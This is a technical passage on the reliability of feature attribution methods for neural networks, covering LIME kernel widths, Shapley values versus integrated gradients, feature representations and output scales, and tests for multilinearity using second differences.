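"Local" in these experiments therefore means a substantial part of the dataset, together with the boxes that join it to the mean. Good results over this region are more impressive than they would be in a small ball. Over the 89 test points, the single-feature attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.994 with the exact ones. The average was only 0.64 for pairs and 0.14 for triples, so the evidence that the model is simple over this region does not extend to joint effects.

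Heidari and colleagues recommend a smaller neighbourhood when the method performs poorly, but they report no experiment that varies its size. Using less noise or a smaller cohort does not change the box for a given query point. If the network bends between that point and the mean, only a different baseline makes the box smaller.

### What a smaller region gains and loses

Suppose a feature moves a distance $h$, and the output has slope $s$ and curvature $\kappa$ in that feature. The output changes by about $sh$, and the largest gap between it and the straight line joining its two end values is about $\kappa h^2/8$. Halving $h$ divides the gap by four but also halves the change to be explained, so the relative error only halves. A smaller region therefore helps someone who needs prices accurate to a fixed amount more than someone who needs each attribution accurate to within 5 per cent.

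Where the slope is zero, shrinking the region may not reduce the relative error. For example, the best straight-line fit to $a^2$ over samples symmetric around $a=0$ is flat, so its $R^2$ is zero at every radius.

Smaller regions can also make a fitted explanation less stable. *OptiLIME* (2020) examines the trade-off between fit and stability for LIME, a method that fits a linear surrogate to random samples and gives more weight to those near the query point. The kernel width sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. On a toy dataset, widening the kernel lowered the surrogate's $R^2$ and made its coefficients more consistent across repeated runs. A narrow kernel gives weight to few samples, so each run depends heavily on which ones it draws.

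The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2/\sum w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight of sample $i$, measures how many samples effectively contribute to the fit. A thousand samples have an effective size of ten if ten of them share all the weight equally. *LEMON* (2026), a method for models that combine several types of input, selects its distance weights by how well the surrogate fits held-out samples. It also sets a minimum effective sample size and penalises kernels that concentrate on too few samples. This prevents a tiny region from being selected merely because it contains almost nothing to fit. But selecting by fit still favours regions that are easy for the surrogate, and these may not be relevant to the user's question.

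Shrinking the region does not always help. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) reports that both the theoretical guarantee and the measured error improved as explanations became more local, except on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. The surrogates for COMPAS had by far the largest cross-validation error in the study, which suggests that the model had little local structure at any of the region sizes tested. The guarantee was also very conservative. For the census dataset Adult, it required on the order of $10^{11}$ samples, when about $10^3$ were enough in practice.

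### LIME's kernel width as a warning

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analyse LIME with the weight

$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{\|x_i-\xi\|^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

where $\xi$ is the query point, $x_i$ a sample and $\nu$ the kernel width. The default software for tabular data measures distance differently. It divides each feature into bins, and the squared distance is the number of features on which the sample and the query point fall in different bins.

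Published values for the default width differ. For $d$ features, *Explaining the Explainer* gives $0.75d$, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives $\sqrt{0.75d}$, and *s-LIME* (Gaudel et al., 2022) gives 0.75. For ten features these are 7.5, 2.7 and 0.75. In the formula above, with the binned distance, a sample that differs from the query point on every feature then gets a weight of 0.91, 0.51 or 0.0001, compared with 1 for an identical sample. Under the first two values, even the furthest samples keep at least half the maximum weight, so the fit is close to a global one.

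Drawing more samples does not remove the effect of the width. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* proves that the coefficients settle at fixed values as the number of samples grows, but these values depend on the width $\nu$. In an experiment, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. The default width for text is 25. Both signs can be correct, because they describe the model's average behaviour over different regions.

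Gaudel and colleagues varied the width for a random forest trained on the wine dataset. Increasing it from 0.75 to 100 changed the ranking of the features, and at 0.1 every coefficient was zero. This is probably because, under the formula, a sample that differs in a single bin has a weight of $e^{-50}$ at a width of 0.1. The regression then has almost no data, and LIME's default penalty on large coefficients pulls them all to zero. Those zeros do not show that the features are unimportant. Sampling points close to the query point would avoid this problem, but a forest's output is constant between its thresholds, so the slope there can still be zero.

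### A surrogate that fits one region can fail in another

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat attribution methods as fitting a simple function $g$ to the model $f$ over a chosen distribution of inputs around the query point. They prove a "no free lunch" theorem about this choice. Let $\mathcal G$ be the class of permitted surrogates, $\mathcal X$ the input space and $\ell$ the error at an input. The distance from the model to the class is the smallest worst-case error that any surrogate can achieve:

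$$d(f,\mathcal G)=\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\max_{x\in\mathcal X}\ell(f,g,x).$$

However well a surrogate fits one neighbourhood of a query point, there is another neighbourhood of the same point where its largest error is at least $d(f,\mathcal G)$. The proof uses the line segment from the query point to the input where the surrogate's error is largest.

For example, suppose the surrogate for $f(a)=a^2$ must be a straight line and the query point is $a=2$. The tangent $4a-4$ is accurate to within 0.01 between 1.9 and 2, but it is wrong by 4 at $a=0$. Every straight line has a maximum error of at least ½ on the interval from 0 to 2, which is the path that integrated gradients would follow from a baseline of zero.

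The theorem makes no assumption about the model, but it is vacuous when the distance is zero. If the surrogates are multilinear functions and the input space is the box, a network that is multilinear across the box has distance zero, and a surrogate can match it everywhere in the box. When the distance is small but not zero, the theorem guarantees only an error of that size. The theorem is compatible with trusting a surrogate in a region we have checked, but it does not justify using the surrogate outside that region.

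### Impossibility results for complete and linear attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether attributions reveal how a model responds when one feature changes slightly. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including Shapley values and integrated gradients. A method is linear in this sense if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature receives the same attribution as it would from its own function alone.

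The theorem assumes that the baseline reaches outside the interval the user asks about, which is a small one around the query point. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption. When both assumptions hold, no test that uses only the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off between false alarms and missed effects than random guessing.

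For a model with a single feature, baseline 0 and query point 1, completeness forces the attribution to be $f(1)-f(0)$. The function $f(a)=a$ gets an attribution of 1, and so does a function that rises from 0 at the baseline to 1.2 at $a=0.8$ and then falls with slope −1 to reach 1 at the query point. Near the query point, increasing the feature raises the output of the first function and lowers the output of the second. The attribution doesn't determine how the model behaves there, because the model can do anything between the baseline and the region around the query point.

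A check that the network is multilinear across the box rules out the second function, because it bends. But multilinearity alone does not make the attributions answer this question. Compare

$$f_1=a-2b\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2=3a-4ab$$

with baseline $(0,0)$ and query point $(1,1)$. Both are multilinear, and both have Shapley values of 1 for $a$ and −2 for $b$. At the query point, though, the slope in $a$ is 1 for the first function and −1 for the second. The interaction is what distinguishes them: it is 0 in one case and −4 in the other. For a multilinear function with no interactions above pairs, the slope in feature $i$ times its distance from the baseline is

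$$h_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)=\phi_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\ne i}m_{ij},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is the pairwise interaction. This gives $1-2=-1$ for the second function. A user can therefore escape the impossibility result with a verified multilinear region and the interactions as well as the Shapley values. The region must also extend past the query point if the question is what happens when the feature increases further.

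Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks, ten per dataset. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and compared the network's response with the response predicted from the attributions. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing on both tabular and image data. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but not on images. Results were similar for intervals between 1 and 50 per cent of the range. With smaller intervals, rounding sometimes left the output unchanged, which sets a practical lower limit on the size of a region. The experiments did not separate curvature from interactions, so they don't show how attributions would perform on networks that pass a multilinearity check.

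### When an explanation adds information

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds for someone who already knows the prediction. They start with the class of functions that the model could be. The prediction narrows this class to the functions that give the same output at the query point, and the explanation narrows it again. They call an explanation informative if the second step reduces the class's Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well its functions can fit random labels.

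A gradient is informative if the model is known to be linear, since the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. The gradient is no longer informative if the model is known only to be differentiable and within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Adding a tiny, steep ripple can give such a function any gradient at the query point without changing its outputs at the data points. Bilodeau and colleagues show that gradients do detect whether a feature matters for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model, since a function can have a zero gradient at the query point and still change sharply a short distance away.

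Some explanations that are not informative in general become informative when the model is simple enough. Gradients become informative when the model's slopes and curvature are low enough. Shapley values are not informative for decision trees in general, but they are for shallow trees, which can combine only a few features at a time. Günther and colleagues also prove that an explanation can become informative if it is guaranteed to stay valid throughout a neighbourhood.

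Checking that a model's outputs are within $\varepsilon$ of a linear function does not make its gradient reliable, because a small ripple in the outputs can still have a steep slope. The same ripple can distort integrated gradients. Shapley values computed from coalitions are safer, because their $2\varepsilon$ error bound requires the model to be close to the linear function only at the corners of the region, and one can check every corner when there are few features. No finite sample can rule out a ripple between the sampled points, so a guarantee for gradients needs a proven bound on curvature.

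*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives a result of this type for features between 0 and 1. It applies to complete and linear methods that give zero to features with no effect on the model, and whose attributions change by at most $L$ times any small change in the model's outputs. Such a method gives the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder of size at most $LdM/2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $M$ is the largest curvature anywhere in the unit cube. Because $M$ covers the whole cube, low curvature near the query point is not enough to make this bound small.

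If a method evaluates the model only in the box, we can rescale the box to the unit cube and apply the bound there. But the condition is stricter than multilinearity requires, because $M$ includes mixed derivatives and so is 1 for the product $ab$, which is multilinear. The limit on sensitivity to output changes also excludes integrated gradients, as the ripple shows.

### Fixing the question, the baseline and the region

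The question has to be chosen first because it determines the region the explanation must cover. Someone selling a house might ask how much ten more square metres would add to its price. This question covers a short interval in one feature, and the simplest way to answer it is to evaluate the network at several values in that interval, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Someone who asks why the house costs 40,000 more than a typical one needs a baseline to represent the typical house, and the explanation must cover the whole box of feature values between the two houses.

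The baseline is the input that the attributions use for comparison. Sarpong and Commey list several options: all zeros, the population mean, a row from the training data, and references specific to the type of input, such as a blurred image. The mean can be an impossible input, such as a house with 0.4 of a garage, and using a real house avoids this. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) recommends choosing baselines that have a clear meaning in the application and checking how the conclusions change with other baselines. Changing the baseline from a typical house nationwide to a typical house in the same street may make the box much smaller, but the attributions then explain only how the house differs from its neighbours.

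The baseline and the method determine the region. Diagonal probing uses one box for each pair of query point and baseline, so a cohort or a set of background rows requires many boxes. If the network is not simple enough in the region, one can use a method that needs only the masked game, or change the baseline and state the new question that the attribution answers. Shrinking a sampling ball without changing the baseline does not help.

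A report of the result should give each feature's distance from the baseline, both in training standard deviations and in the feature's own units. For the house, a useful entry would be "floor area: 1.5 standard deviations, or 45 square metres, above the baseline". A single Euclidean radius is hard to interpret because it grows with the number of features. Noise of 0.1 standard deviations per feature gives a radius of about 0.3 with ten features and 1 with a hundred. For a sampled neighbourhood, *Context-Adaptive Inference* also recommends reporting the sampling distribution and the surrogate's $R^2$ within it. For a weighted fit, the reader needs the kernel width, the distance formula and the effective sample size.

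## Preparing the features and the output scale

A network that bends across the box may stop bending once one expresses its features differently. Replacing $a$ with $a^2$, for example, makes $a^2b$ multilinear. A feature map of this kind works whenever the network has the form

$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=F\bigl(g_1(x_1),\dots,g_n(x_n)\bigr),$$

where $F$ is multilinear and each $g_i$ is a curve in one feature. As one feature moves, the output must trace the same curve whatever values the other features take, apart from a stretch and a shift. In $a^2b$, changing $b$ only stretches the parabola in $a$. The function $ab+a^2c$ fails the condition, because it is a straight line in $a$ when $c=0$ and a parabola when $b=0$. A map with two outputs for $a$, known as channels, solves this by supplying both $a$ and $a^2$.

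### What a feature map does to the attributions

Suppose each $g_i$ is invertible and the baseline goes through the same map as the query point. Inverting the map returns $x_i$ when feature $i$ is present and $x'_i$ when it is absent, so for each coalition, the network receives the same input as it would without the map. Each coalition's value in the masked game is therefore unchanged, and so are the Shapley values and interactions.

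Economists call this property ordinality. Sprumont (1996), in *Ordinal Cost Sharing*, proposed it as a requirement for dividing costs. The journal version uses it to characterise the Shapley–Shubik method and notes that the Aumann–Shapley method, the counterpart of integrated gradients in economics, lacks it.

Integrated gradients depends on the path between the endpoints, and transforming a feature nonlinearly changes that path. Suppose a firm's spending is quantity times price, and quantity rises from 1 to 10 while price rises from 1 to 2. Spending rises by 19, and integrated gradients and Shapley values both attribute 13.5 of this to quantity and 5.5 to price. If the feature is instead the logarithm of quantity, spending is no longer multilinear in the features, and the straight path passes through a quantity of 3.16 at its midpoint instead of 5.5. Integrated gradients then attributes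 15.09 to quantity and 3.91 to price, while the Shapley values stay at 13.5 and 5.5.

Diagonal probing also depends on the map, because the map determines which point is halfway. With one invertible channel per feature, one can still probe the network itself by converting each intermediate value back to the original feature, but this is usually impossible with several channels per feature. For example, halfway between their values at $a = 0$ and $a = 1$, the channels $a$ and $a^2$ both equal ½, but no value of $a$ gives that pair. Only a surrogate that takes the channels as inputs can be evaluated there.

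### What each kind of map can remove

Standardising a feature only shifts and rescales it, so it neither adds nor removes curvature. It also leaves Shapley values and integrated gradients unchanged, a property that Sun and Sundararajan call affine scale invariance and illustrate with Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) proves that, among methods that follow a single monotone path, only integrated gradients combines this invariance with equal treatment of interchangeable features. Plain gradients do depend on units, so a slope per degree Celsius is 1.8 times the slope per degree Fahrenheit.

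These guarantees fail if the baseline is not transformed along with the data. For a temperature feature, a baseline of zero means the freezing point of water in Celsius, a much colder day in Fahrenheit and the average day after standardising. Koenen and Wright (2024) simulated this effect in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, using twelve features and 200 repetitions per setting. They trained networks on unscaled data, standardised data and data divided by each feature's largest absolute value, then correlated the attributions with the known effects. With a zero baseline, attributions on non-standardised data became less accurate and less stable as the effects became more complex. Using the feature means as the baseline corrected this for integrated gradients and similar methods. The simulated effects were additive, so the experiment does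 not show how scaling affects interactions.

Taking the logarithm of a feature straightens a response in which each doubling of the feature adds the same amount to the output. It requires positive values, and it curves a response that was already straight, as in the spending example. A quantile map replaces each value with the share of the data below it, which compresses long tails. But it stretches the scale where the data are dense, which may not be where the network's response bends. For a normally distributed feature, the first standard deviation above the median covers 34 percentage points and the second only 14, so a straight response becomes curved on the quantile scale. Values beyond the range of the training data usually all map to 0 or 1, so the map can't be inverted there.

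Polynomial maps supply $x,x^2,\dots,x^k$ and can exactly represent any function that is a polynomial of degree at most $k$ in each feature. Fourier maps supply sines and cosines, which suit periodic effects such as time of day. With a baseline of zero, one must subtract 1 from each cosine channel so that an absent feature maps to zero. Both kinds of map increase the number of coefficients. For ten features, a general multilinear surrogate has 1,024 coefficients with one channel per feature, 59,049 with two and almost 10 million with four. A tensor network can store these compactly, but one still has to fit them to a few hundred outputs of the neural network.

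Learned maps fit the curves together with the surrogate. Heidari and colleagues use a small network for each feature, with one hidden layer of 64 ReLU units. Such a map can bend wherever needed to fit the data, but each feature still has a single channel that all its interactions must share.

None of these maps can exactly represent a threshold on a combination of features. Consider $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ with both features between 0 and 1. As $a$ increases, the output starts to rise at $a=½$ when $b=½$, and at $a=¾$ when $b=¼$. Because the bend moves with $b$, no finite number of channels for $a$ can reproduce all the curves exactly, though more channels can approximate them more closely. Smooth functions of a sum can be much easier. For example, $e^{a+b}$ is the product of $e^a$ and $e^b$, so it needs one channel per feature, and $(a+b)^2=a^2+2ab+b^2$ needs two per feature.

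### The Diabetes ablation

Heidari and colleagues tested how many channels their surrogate needs on the Diabetes dataset. The table shows the cosine similarity between the surrogate's attributions and the exact values, which is 1 when the two are proportional. Order 1 refers to Shapley values, order 2 to pairwise interactions and order 3 to interactions among triples.

| Feature map | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
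|---|---|---|---|
| Raw features | 0.996 | 0.71 | 0.12 |
| Learned, 1 channel | 0.995 | 0.667 | 0.141 |
| Learned, 2 channels | 0.973 | 0.525 | 0.130 |
| Learned, 4 channels | 0.997 | 0.789 | 0.303 |
| Learned, 8 channels | 0.994 | 0.663 | 0.212 |

According to the paper's main text, the one-channel map "significantly improves" orders 2 and 3 across the benchmarks. On Diabetes, however, the score fell from 0.71 to 0.667 at order 2 and rose only from 0.12 to 0.141 at order 3. Neither difference is convincing. Elsewhere in the paper, the one-channel map scores 0.637 and 0.644 at order 2, so results for nominally similar surrogates vary by about 0.03. At order 3, the standard deviation across the 89 test points was about 0.4 in the main experiment, so the standard error of the mean was about 0.04. The ablation covers only Diabetes, so the claim may still hold for the other two datasets, Concrete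 and Energy.

Four channels did best at every order, but the pattern is irregular. A two-channel map can represent anything a one-channel map can by setting the second channel to zero, so its lower scores must come from poor optimisation, overfitting or an unlucky run. The main text recommends "modest lifts" with two channels plus a constant, the setting that did worst here at orders 1 and 2.

Even the four-channel result for triples is of little practical use. One of the sampling methods in the paper's comparison had a cosine similarity of exactly zero on every test point at its smallest budgets, which suggests that it returned only zeros. Its mean squared error at order 3 was $1.37\times10^{-4}$, lower than the $1.72$ to $2.06\times10^{-4}$ of the learned maps. Assuming that triples do not interact would therefore have been more accurate. For pairs, the four-channel surrogate was more accurate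 than the method that apparently returned zeros, with an error of $2.82\times10^{-4}$ compared with $5.95\times10^{-4}$.

On this evidence, someone who needs only Shapley values has little reason to use a learned map, since raw features already reached 0.996. For pairwise interactions, it is worth trying several numbers of channels, with repeated runs for each, and choosing between them on coalitions held out from the fitting.

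### Probability or log-odds

A classifier usually computes a score $s$ and converts it to a probability $p$ with a sigmoid, $p=\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The score is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$. Suppose the score is $a+b$, the baseline is $(0,0)$ and the query point is $(2,2)$.

| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0.500 |
| $a$ alone, or $b$ alone | 2 | 0.881 |
| Both features | 4 | 0.982 |
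| Effect of each feature alone | 2 | 0.381 |
| Interaction | 0 | −0.280 |
| Shapley value of each feature | 2 | 0.241 |

The classifier is additive in log-odds, but its probability output has an interaction almost three quarters the size of a main effect. The interaction comes entirely from the cap on probability at 1. Either feature alone raises the probability to 0.881, so the other can add little. No feature map can remove this interaction across the box, because the sigmoid acts as a soft threshold on $a+b$, but changing the output scale to log-odds removes it completely.

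The output scale can also change which feature ranks highest. For example, if the baseline log-odds is 2 and three features add 3, 3 and −2.5, the third feature has the smallest effect in log-odds but the largest in probability, where the Shapley values are 0.154, 0.154 and −0.192. This happens because the baseline probability is already 0.88, so it has much more room to fall than to rise.

Both answers are correct, but they measure different things. A log-odds attribution describes how a feature multiplies the odds, so a contribution of 2 multiplies them by about 7.4. A patient who asks why a risk estimate rose from 50 to 98 per cent probably wants contributions that add up to 48 percentage points. Applying the sigmoid to each log-odds attribution does not give those contributions. Instead, one can fit a surrogate in log-odds, where the network may be simpler, apply the sigmoid to its output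 for every coalition, and compute Shapley values from the results. With ten features, this takes 1,024 quick surrogate evaluations and no further calls to the network.

Converting log-odds to probabilities also shrinks errors, since the sigmoid's slope never exceeds ¼ and an error of $\varepsilon$ in log-odds therefore becomes at most $\varepsilon/4$ in probability. The opposite conversion can greatly magnify errors when the probability is near 0 or 1, so a surrogate that is accurate in probability may be useless in log-odds there. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 differ by 2.3 in log-odds.

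Users should check which scale their software explains. According to Koenen and Wright, most attribution methods for neural networks explain the values before the final activation. Kernel SHAP, by contrast, can explain probabilities directly.

The same choice arises in regression. The logarithm of spending is the logarithm of quantity plus the logarithm of price, so the earlier example has no interaction on that scale. The change in quantity multiplies spending by 10, and the change in price multiplies it by 2.

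### When a new representation changes the question

Binning a feature discards some of its information, unlike applying an invertible map. Suppose a person is 30, the baseline age is 40, and the only bins are "under 50" and "50 and over". Both ages fall in the same bin, so age gets an attribution of zero whatever the model does between 30 and 40.

Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied such choices in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. They used census data from Virginia for two tasks: predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 (46,144 people, 8 features) and predicting public health coverage (25,524 people, 16 features). They trained XGBoost models, which are ensembles of decision trees, and explained them with SHAP, the widely used software for Shapley values.

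In the first set of experiments, they binned age and retrained the model each time. Age's rank among the inputs moved by up to 20 positions for some people, and where age had been the most important feature, it often fell by three to five positions. A shift of 20 is possible with eight features because the ranking counts each category of a categorical feature separately. Because retraining produces a different model, these shifts reflect changes in both the model and the explanation.

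The second set is more relevant to someone explaining an existing model. Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the representation of its inputs. For one person, sorting age into 12 equal-width bins and replacing it with the bin's median reduced its attribution from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth. They also used an optimiser to search for bin boundaries that would make age look unimportant, as a company might do before an audit. In the binned runs, the share of explanations that still added up to the model's original decision ranged from 88.6 per cent with two bins on the income task to 97.4 per cent with seven on the coverage task. Merging White and Black respondents into one category reduced the importance of race to nearly zero on the coverage task, while 98 per cent of explanations still matched the original decision. Agreement with the decision is therefore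 a poor safeguard, because an explanation can agree and still hide a feature the model uses.

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) shows that, when the model stays fixed, Kernel SHAP on a pipeline that bins one feature gives the same result as Kernel SHAP on the original model with that feature already binned in the query point and background data. This is because binning the feature before combining the query point with a background row gives the same input as binning it afterwards. The explanation is therefore correct for the binned data, which differ slightly from the original person and population.

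Patel measured the effect by explaining a fixed random forest's income predictions for 120 people under six schemes for binning age. The median change in the attribution of age was 2.4 to 59 times the change from rerunning Kernel SHAP with a different random seed. These ratios were large because the random variation was tiny, and the largest median change was only about 0.02 in probability. The median overlap in the top three features was complete under every scheme, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8 per cent of people. These typical shifts are much milder than the extreme cases in Hwang and colleagues' study. Ordinary binning may be harmless for someone who wants a shortlist of features, but not for someone who must tell an applicant how much age counted.

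Combining features changes the question more drastically. In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, an advertiser pays for clicks from search engines and from other websites. The price per click doubles from $1 to $2 for search and from $0.01 to $0.02 for websites, while website clicks rise from 100 to 10,000 and search clicks stay at 100. Total spending rises by $299. If the two prices and two click counts are separate features, the price increases together account for $150.50 of the rise. If the only features are total clicks and average price, the average price is attributed about −$2,397, because the 9,900 extra website clicks lower the average even though both prices doubled. Rotating the features has a similar drawback. Using $a+b$ as a feature turns a threshold on the sum into a bend along one feature, but the attributions no longer separate $a$ from $b$.

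| Change | Shapley values | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| New units or standardising, with the baseline converted | same | same |
| Logarithm or another invertible curve, with the baseline converted | same | can change |
| Several channels that enter and leave as one feature | same | can change |
| Each channel or category treated as its own feature | can change | can change |
| Binning or merging categories | can change | can change |
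| Sums, averages or rotations of features | can change | can change |
| Probability in place of log-odds | can change | can change |

The first three rows leave what Shapley values measure unchanged. Categorical features belong in the third row only if all their columns switch together, since switching columns separately can create a person with two occupations or none. Patel avoids this by giving the explainer one column per original feature and converting categories into separate columns inside the model pipeline.

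To check a particular change, one can run the old and new pipelines on the same coalitions. If the outputs agree on all of them to within rounding, the masked game and its Shapley values are the same. A single clear mismatch means the game has changed.

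## Measuring how far the output bends along single features

After choosing the region, the features and the output scale, one can test whether the network is close to multilinear by moving one feature at a time. For feature $i$, the test uses the second difference

$$D_i(x,h)=f(x+he_i)+f(x-he_i)-2f(x),$$

where $x$ is a point in the box and $he_i$ adds $h$ to feature $i$ and leaves the others alone. If the output is a straight line in feature $i$, the change on one side cancels the change on the other and $D_i$ is zero. A continuous function is multilinear exactly when this holds for every feature, point and step size. Unlike the condition on second derivatives, the test also works for networks with kinks.

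### How the second difference changes with the step size

For a smooth curve and a small step, the second difference $D_i$ is about $h^2$ times the second derivative, so halving $h$ divides $D_i$ by about four. If the curve instead has a kink at a distance $d$ from $x$, where the slope changes by $s$, $D_i$ is zero until $h$ exceeds $d$ and then equals $s(h-d)$.

| Step $h$ | Smooth curve, second derivative 0.6 | Kink at distance ⅓, slope change 0.9 | Kink at $x$ itself, slope change 0.6 |
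|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| ½ | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.300 |
| ¼ | 0.038 | 0 | 0.150 |
| ⅛ | 0.009 | 0 | 0.075 |

The first two columns agree at the two largest steps, so telling a smooth curve from a kink requires at least three step sizes.

The test also needs several centres, because the second difference is zero for every $h$ if the curve is antisymmetric about the centre, as a sigmoid is about its midpoint. The ripple $e\sin(\omega(a-b))$, which distorts integrated gradients, has the same symmetry about every point on the diagonal $a=b$, so a test centred only on the straight line from baseline to query point would not detect it.

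A simple design evaluates the network at nine evenly spaced values of a feature, from its baseline value to its query-point value, while the other features stay fixed. If the range has length 1, these nine outputs give one second difference with $h=½$, five with $h=¼$ and seven with $h=⅛$. One then repeats this with the other features set both at corners of the box and at random points inside it.

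With ten features and ten settings per feature, the test requires 900 outputs. Computing the Shapley values with no assumption about curvature requires 1,024, one for each coalition, so the test saves little computation for a single query point. With twenty features, the test requires 1,800 outputs, while computing the Shapley values without that assumption requires over a million.

Very small steps are of little use because rounding error can obscure the second difference. Single-precision arithmetic keeps about seven digits, so an output near 1 has a rounding error of up to about $10^{-7}$. At $h=0.001$, the smooth curve in the table has a second difference of only $6\times10^{-7}$. Double precision reduces the rounding error, but larger steps matter more for attribution across a box.

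### Comparing the bend with the change to be explained

When $h$ is half of a feature's range, half the second difference at the midpoint is the gap between the network's output and the straight line joining its values at the two ends. Let $B_i$ be the largest such gap anywhere along the range of feature $i$, with the other features anywhere in the box. We can turn the network into its multilinear extension by replacing its response with a straight line in one feature at a time. Replacing the response in feature $i$ changes the output by at most $B_i$, because the earlier replacements only average outputs, and averaging cannot enlarge a gap. The network is therefore within $B_1+\dots+B_n$ of its extension, and the attributions from diagonal probing differ from the Shapley values by at most twice that sum.

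If each gap is largest at the midpoint, the error is at most the sum over features of the largest full-width second difference. A single kink away from the midpoint can make the true gap up to twice the midpoint value, so taking the largest gap among all nine points is safer.

Suppose a house's predicted price is 40,000 above that of a typical house, and the full-width second differences add up to 1,200. The error in each probed attribution is then at most 1,200, or 3 per cent of the total change. This may be acceptable if floor area accounts for 25,000, but not if the user cares about a feature that accounts for 2,000. Dividing by the total change is also misleading when large positive and negative attributions cancel. It is better to compare the bound with the smallest attribution, or difference between attributions, that affects the decision. The test samples only some settings, so it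 only estimates the bound and can't guarantee it.

The bound can be much too pessimistic, because some bending causes no attribution error. On the interval from 0 to 1, the full-width second difference of $a^2$ is ½ whatever the other features are, while that of $a^2b$ is $b/2$, which varies from 0 to ½. Diagonal probing and integrated gradients are exact for $a^2$ but wrong for $a^2b$. To remove the curvature that belongs to one feature alone, one can subtract the second difference measured with the other features at baseline, then apply the bound to what remains. This subtraction is not appropriate for a multilinear surrogate fitted to raw feature values, which cannot represent $a^2$ at intermediate points.

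### Why a hidden unit cannot produce an interaction alone

In a network with one hidden layer, each unit computes a weighted sum of the features and passes it through an activation function $\sigma$:

$$f(x)=\sum_k v_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x+c_k).$$

If $\sigma$ is smooth, the second derivatives of a single unit are

$$\frac{\partial^2}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\,v\,\sigma(w\cdot x+c)=v\,w_iw_j\,\sigma''(w\cdot x+c).$$

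The mixed derivative is nonzero only if $w_i$, $w_j$ and $\sigma''$ are all nonzero. The second derivatives along each feature, which are proportional to $w_i^2$ and $w_j^2$, are then nonzero too, so a unit of this kind cannot produce an interaction between two features without also bending along each one. The magnitude of the mixed derivative equals the geometric mean of the magnitudes of the two single-feature curvatures.

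A network can still be multilinear without being linear if the curvature cancels across units. The identity

$$ab=\tfrac14\bigl[(a+b)^2-(a-b)^2\bigr]$$

shows how this works with two units whose activation is the square.

| | Curvature in $a$ | Curvature in $b$ | Mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a+b)^2/4$ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| $-(a-b)^2/4$ | −½ | −½ | ½ |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The single-feature curvatures have opposite signs and cancel, while the mixed derivatives add up. The architecture doesn't enforce this cancellation, so if the weights of one unit change slightly, some curvature remains. Training on data from a multilinear process pushes the network toward the cancellation where there is data, but less so elsewhere in the box.

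Deeper networks have the same problem. When a unit's input $u(x)$ is itself a nonlinear function of the features, its output's second derivatives are $\sigma''(u)\,u_iu_j+\sigma'(u)\,u_{ij}$, where subscripts denote derivatives. The first term again adds curvature in each feature, and the second passes on interactions from earlier layers.

Units that multiply two signals are an exception. The product $(w\cdot x)(r\cdot x)$ has curvature $2w_ir_i$ in feature $i$, so it is multilinear if no feature enters both factors. Many language models have gates that compute such products, but the same features usually enter both factors.

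### Piecewise linear networks

A ReLU network divides its inputs into linear regions. Within a region every hidden unit is either always on or always off, so the network computes one affine function. Barua, Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping*, compute this function directly. For a network with two hidden layers, they place a diagonal matrix of ones and zeros after each hidden layer's weights, with a zero for each unit that is off, and multiply everything out:

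$$f(x)=A_rx+D_r,\qquad A_r=W_3\,\mathrm{diag}(S_2)\,W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(S_1)\,W_1.$$

The constant $D_r$ collects the biases in the same way. If the whole box lies in region $r$, each feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the baseline.

Barua and colleagues also propose using the formula for exact "what-if" analysis, in which a developer changes a feature and calculates the new output. The calculation is exact only while the changed input stays in region $r$. For example, at $(1,1)$ the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ has the formula $a+b-1$. Setting both features to zero in the formula gives $-1$, but the function's output at $(0,0)$ is $0$.

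The same function shows that features can interact even where every second derivative is zero. Its mixed derivative is zero on both sides of the line $a+b=1$ and undefined on the line, so the interaction of 1 between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ comes entirely from crossing it. Calculating the Hessian (the matrix of all second derivatives) at points on either side, however many, would not reveal this interaction.

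A ReLU network that is exactly multilinear across a box must be affine there, because a multilinear function is a polynomial, and a polynomial that equals an affine function on one linear region equals it everywhere. A ReLU network with feature interactions in the box can therefore be approximately multilinear there, but not exactly.

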